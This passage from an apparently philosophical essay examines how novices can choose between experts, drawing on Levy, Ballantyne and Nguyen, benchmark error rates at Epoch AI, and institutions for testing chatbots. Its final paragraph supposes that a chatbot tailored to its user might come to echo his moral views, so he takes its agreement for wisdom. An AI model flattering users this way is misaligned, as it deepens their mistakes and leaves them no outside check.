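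This evidence is exoteric, meaning that a novice can understand it. Someone who can't solve any FrontierMath problem can still read in Epoch AI's changelog how many problems Epoch AI corrected and removed. Marchal and colleagues name demonstrable competence and falsifiability among the properties that would make an AI system trustworthy, and it makes sense to ask the same of the people who test AI systems. Anderson's procedure likewise includes checking whether experts respond to evidence against them.

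An admission that nobody asked for is stronger evidence of an evaluator's honesty than one made under pressure. OpenAI withdrew its own recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro when it found the broken tasks, even though this was embarrassing. OpenAI had also paid for much of FrontierMath, owned 300 of the questions and could see most of the solutions. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had not explained this relationship clearly enough, but only after contributors and others had raised concerns.

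An evaluator's willingness to correct mistakes also doesn't show that it can tell how many are left. Before the 2026 review, Epoch AI wrote in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* that it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems, and it allowed for 10% to be cautious. The review found errors in 42%. Epoch AI's researchers had also estimated that no more than 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified were flawed, but at least 16% were. A novice can compare these figures without knowing any mathematics or programming, and they give her good reason to expect more errors than an evaluator estimates.

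## Whether judging a source takes the expertise the novice lacks

A novice who compares an evaluator's first estimate of its errors with the number it later found gets both figures from the evaluator, so the comparison helps her only if she is right to believe that the evaluator reports its mistakes honestly. The philosopher Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks the same is true of nearly everything a novice could use to choose between experts. He thinks she can use such evidence well only if she already trusts the right people.

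### Questions for insiders

Levy accepts that Goldman's five kinds of evidence are signs of a reliable expert and that people already use them, but he doubts they can help someone who does not know whom to believe. His main example is the public dispute about climate change.

Suppose a novice learns that climate scientists have reached a consensus. A sceptic can accept that the consensus exists but blame it on groupthink, saying that scientists hide their doubts or follow each other under political pressure. If that were true, their agreement would be weaker evidence, so the novice has to decide whether the scientists are independent enough for her to rely on their consensus.

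But no good scientist is fully independent. A biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust, and would lose confidence in a hypothesis that seemed to conflict with it. She probably also ignores some lines of research because her colleagues have given up on them. Levy points out that the right amount of deference varies between fields, and even between branches of one field. So a novice who learns that glaciologists rely heavily on each other would have to know a good deal of glaciology to tell whether they do so too much.

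The other criteria raise similar questions. Some climate sceptics have financial reasons to mislead people, but scientists need grants and want prestige, and the sceptics say this distorts their work. A common answer is that any scientist who overturned the consensus would become famous. Levy replies that the evidence would take years and many laboratories to collect, and that financial and social pressure within the field might stop the work before then. He doesn't believe this is happening in climate science, but he thinks a novice who seriously wondered about it could not rule it out. Credentials don't settle the matter either, since the sceptics' allies included Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences.

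Track records, Goldman's best evidence, have limits too. Even with a mechanic, the fact that new brake pads work well doesn't show that the old ones needed replacing, and in public disputes the two sides often disagree about what counts as success. Whether lockdowns were a good response to COVID-19 depends partly on how much an economic slowdown harms health. Levy notes that researchers still disagree about how the 2008 recession affected health. One study attributes at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America to it, and another more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in the OECD countries, but there is also evidence that total mortality tends to fall in recessions. When specialists can't determine whether predictions about such effects were right, a novice can hardly use them to judge economists and epidemiologists.

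Some track records are obvious to everyone, but Levy thinks disputes about those end quickly: "were the criterion useful, we'd already have used it by now."

### Trespassing

Levy compares a novice who judges such questions to an expert who makes judgments outside their own field. Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, gives the example of Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When medical researchers tested and rejected his claims, Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science.

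According to Ballantyne, an expert needs enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Someone who trespasses on another field lacks at least one of these, so any right answer he gives is luck. Once he realises that he is trespassing, he has a reason to doubt his opinion and should become less confident unless he has a good defence. He might argue that the other field has no relevant evidence to add, that his own field's evidence settles the question, or that his skills transfer.

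Ballantyne thinks trespassers can rarely rely on any of these defences. Skills do sometimes transfer. In an experiment he describes, boys who had learned how water bends light needed fewer shots than other boys to hit an underwater target when its depth changed. But a trespasser whose skills transfer may still lack the evidence. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think more trespassers have the necessary skills and evidence than most philosophers recognise, but they add that a trespasser must also know how and to whom to defer. An outsider is unlikely to know this.

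Ballantyne leaves laypeople aside in that paper, but he and Dunning also apply the idea to untrained novices in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*. Levy argues that if a Nobel laureate is unreliable outside his field, a novice with no field will be at least as unreliable. The novice also has a defeater for her choice of expert if she knows she made it by ruling on questions she isn't competent to judge.

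The comparison is imperfect because Pauling judged the medical question himself, while Goldman's novice judges the people who answer it. Levy replies that judging the people takes the same knowledge as judging the question. That seems right if the novice has to decide whether glaciologists defer to each other too much, but not if she only wants to know whether a pharmacist has a licence. Levy would not count looking up a licence as trespassing, because the novice is then relying on the body that issued it.

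### Extending trust

Levy thinks people normally rely on others in this way when they use the criteria, extending trust from sources they already trust to new ones. Someone who trusts universities will trust people with university degrees, and someone who trusts a medical journal will trust the people it publishes.

People who end up with false beliefs do the same. Levy says that neither the average Fox News viewer nor the average *New York Times* reader has investigated the experts their outlet presents. Each sees a name and a position and reasonably relies on the outlet to have chosen well. A viewer who comes to doubt climate change has usually done so because he started by trusting the wrong source, not because he skipped a check that the reader made. Applying the criteria more carefully would not help him.

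The warfarin patient trusts the FDA, so she believes the label on Bactrim. If she had instead trusted a website where she read that drug companies controlled the FDA, she would have been just as careful and dismissed the label.

People are sensitive to signs of incompetence and dishonesty, which protects them from some bad testimony, so Levy does not conclude that her trust is groundless. But he objects that both sides of a lasting dispute have this sensitivity, so it can't show which side trusts well.

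### Fields with no outside test

Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* describes fields in which the difficulty is worse. He calls a field a cognitive island if only people competent in it can recognise competence in it. This is the source premise applied to a single field, and it holds only if non-experts have no test of their own for expertise in that field and the field has no link to another field that they can test.

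A layperson can judge most engineering by its results. She can't follow an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but planes rarely crash, so she has good reason to trust the profession and therefore its licences. A bridge that has carried traffic for fifty years is the same kind of evidence. She can't test particle physics this way directly, but nuclear engineers depend on it, and she can tell that reactors work.

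Nguyen thinks moral and aesthetic judgment are the most likely cognitive islands, meaning subjects in which a person needs expertise to recognise an expert. Someone with poor moral judgment will not recognise good moral advice, and no outside result can show that the advice is good, as a plane staying in the air shows that its engineers were competent. Nguyen cites Sarah McGrath's remark that morality has nothing like an eye exam to show whose judgment is faulty. People with opposed moral views therefore cannot settle their dispute by consulting experts, because they will choose different ones.

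Michael Cholbi drew a bleaker conclusion, that nobody can use moral experts because only people who don't need them can identify them. Nguyen objects that most people are partly competent. Someone who knows he tends to miss racial insensitivity can ask a friend whose judgment he has found sound on other matters. A student can also recognise that a teacher is better than she is if the teacher keeps offering arguments that she had not thought of and, on reflection, finds better than her own.

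But these methods work only for people whose judgment is already fairly good. Suppose a woman picks the moral adviser who agrees with her most often on yes-or-no questions. One candidate is right 90% of the time and the other 10%, and their mistakes are independent of hers. If she is right 70% of the time, she will agree with the better candidate on 66% of questions (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) and with the worse one on 34%. If she is right only 30% of the time, the figures reverse, so she will choose the worse adviser. If she then adopts his answers, her accuracy will fall from 30% to 10%.

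Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. It can happen without anyone being lazy or dishonest, and a person who seeks advice conscientiously may get worse faster. Listening to everyone equally does not reliably fix the problem. Nguyen reports computer models by Bert Baumgaertner in which this policy spread true beliefs only if the more confident people also tended to be right, and otherwise spread the most entrenched beliefs.

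Fields differ in how isolated they are, and people can sometimes build a test where none existed. Nguyen says he can't tell a good proof in number theory from mechanically generated garbage. With a proof checker such as Lean, he could at least check whether a formal proof was valid.

Patients without medical training can see that many treatments work. But this patient's question is harder to check, because she would need results from thousands of people to see which plan was safer. The successes of medicine therefore give her a reason to trust both advisers but no reason to prefer either.

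### How much the novice needs to know

Choosing between two answers may take less knowledge than producing one. Levy allows in a footnote that someone judging a dispute can build on whatever the experts agree about, including which issues matter most. The patient's advisers agree that the antibiotic strengthens warfarin and that her INR would show by how much, so she can concentrate on how soon her clinic could test it. But this works only if the two sides agree on enough. Climate sceptics claim that scientists have manipulated the temperature record, so a novice cannot treat even the record as agreed.

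A general understanding of science may also help, and it doesn't require expertise in the particular field. Levy cites Stephen John's argument that laypeople often expect scientists to work things out individually, so they may mistake ordinary deference for corruption. Ballantyne and Dunning report that people who lacked basic knowledge of the scientific method were mostly dismissive of scientists, while people who understood it well were more trusting. However, trusting scientists more in general doesn't mean being able to tell good ones from bad ones, and people who learned about the scientific method may have trusted scientists already.

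A novice can also learn from a criterion she isn't sure about. Suppose a consensus would form around a claim 90% of the time if the claim were true and 10% of the time if it were false, but under groupthink it would form 90% of the time whether or not the claim were true. If she is certain there is no groupthink, a consensus should raise her confidence from 50% to 90%. If she thinks there is a 50% chance of groupthink, the likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 1.8 (0.9 ÷ 0.5), and her confidence should still rise to 64%. The sceptic's accusation therefore weakens the evidence for her, but it cancels the evidence for someone whose trusted sources have convinced him that groupthink is certain, and Levy thinks the criteria can't help such a person.

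Levy's remark about criteria that people have already used suggests a better objection. Suppose one side has clearly better credentials in 90 of 100 disputes and is right in 85 of those. In the other ten, the credentials are evenly matched and the novice has to guess. If she goes by credentials, she will be right about 90 times in 100. But if the 90 clear cases end quickly, the disputes still in the news will be the ones in which credentials don't help her and she has to guess.

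This objection applies best to disputes that have lasted for years. The patient received her prescription today, and nobody has yet checked her advisers' credentials or interests for her, so a simple check may still settle something. Levy himself says that reminders to check are sometimes useful to people who already trust well. He offers no measurements of how often novices who apply the criteria choose wrongly, so it is hard to say how many of their disputes are like hers rather than like the one about climate change.

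Externalists reply instead that a belief can be justified by facts the believer has no access to, such as the reliability of the method that produced it. On this view, a patient who trusts licensed pharmacists is justified if licences in her country go to competent people, even if she can't prove that they do. A patient in a country where licences are for sale is not justified, even though she reasons the same way.

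This is a good answer to the source premise. If identifying experts means picking them out reliably, some novices can do it without the experts' knowledge. Levy agrees with much of this, since he thinks people can gain knowledge by extending well-placed trust. But externalism does not help the patient learn which kind of country she lives in. Goldman, himself an externalist, hoped to give novices evidence to distinguish good trust from bad, and the externalist reply does not supply it.

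A reliable method can also fail to justify a belief if the person using it has good reason to doubt the method. Levy's argument gives the patient such a reason if she has tried to judge for herself whether pharmacists' training is sound, but not if she has only looked up the licence.

### Institutions and AI systems

Levy concludes that philosophers have little useful advice for novices, and that making good sources easier to recognise would be better. He compares the problem to one that arose when societies grew larger and people began to buy from strangers. Buyers could no longer rely on a seller's personal reputation. Governments created some of the mechanisms that replaced it, and traders created others, such as trade associations and stock exchanges.

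Levy wants similar mechanisms for information. More reliable news sources would reach more people, experts would be more prominent than charlatans, and widely trusted institutions would endorse well-tested claims. He admits this is hard to do without giving governments or companies too much power. Somebody would also have to decide which sources were reliable, and people who already suspect scientists of gatekeeping would probably see that decision as more gatekeeping. The proposal may do more for people who are still undecided.

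The patient trusts the pharmacist because a licensing body she already trusts has examined the pharmacist and can take the licence away. To trust a chatbot in the same way, she would need a similar body to test it. That body would have to be independent of the developers, test chatbots on the kinds of question patients ask, test each new version, and put the results where users would see them.

Existing arrangements provide some of this. The surgeons who rated chatbots' answers about warfarin asked the right kind of question, but few patients will read their paper. Epoch AI and METR publish their tests of leading models, but the work described so far concerns mathematics and software. Few patients will have heard of either organisation, so few already trust them. A health service that tested chatbots, or passed on the results of good tests, would be better placed because many of its patients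 already rely on it.

A good test result would still not show that a particular answer was sound. According to *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025), a human expert's authority on a question depends on both her expertise and how well founded her belief about that question is. The difference between the two matters more for chatbots, because their abilities are less even.

Marchal and colleagues also propose strengthening the institutions and technology around AI systems, including through provenance systems, which record where information came from. If a chatbot's warning about warfarin carried a reliable link to the FDA's label, the patient could trust the warning because she trusts the FDA. She would still not know whether the label settled her choice between the two plans.

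No institution could do the same for moral advice if morality is a cognitive island, because people with different moral views would not accept the same examiners. Marchal and colleagues say developers are working to tailor models to each user's profile. A tailored chatbot might come to share its user's moral views. A user with poor judgment could take its agreement as a sign of wisdom, and he would have no outside test to check this against.
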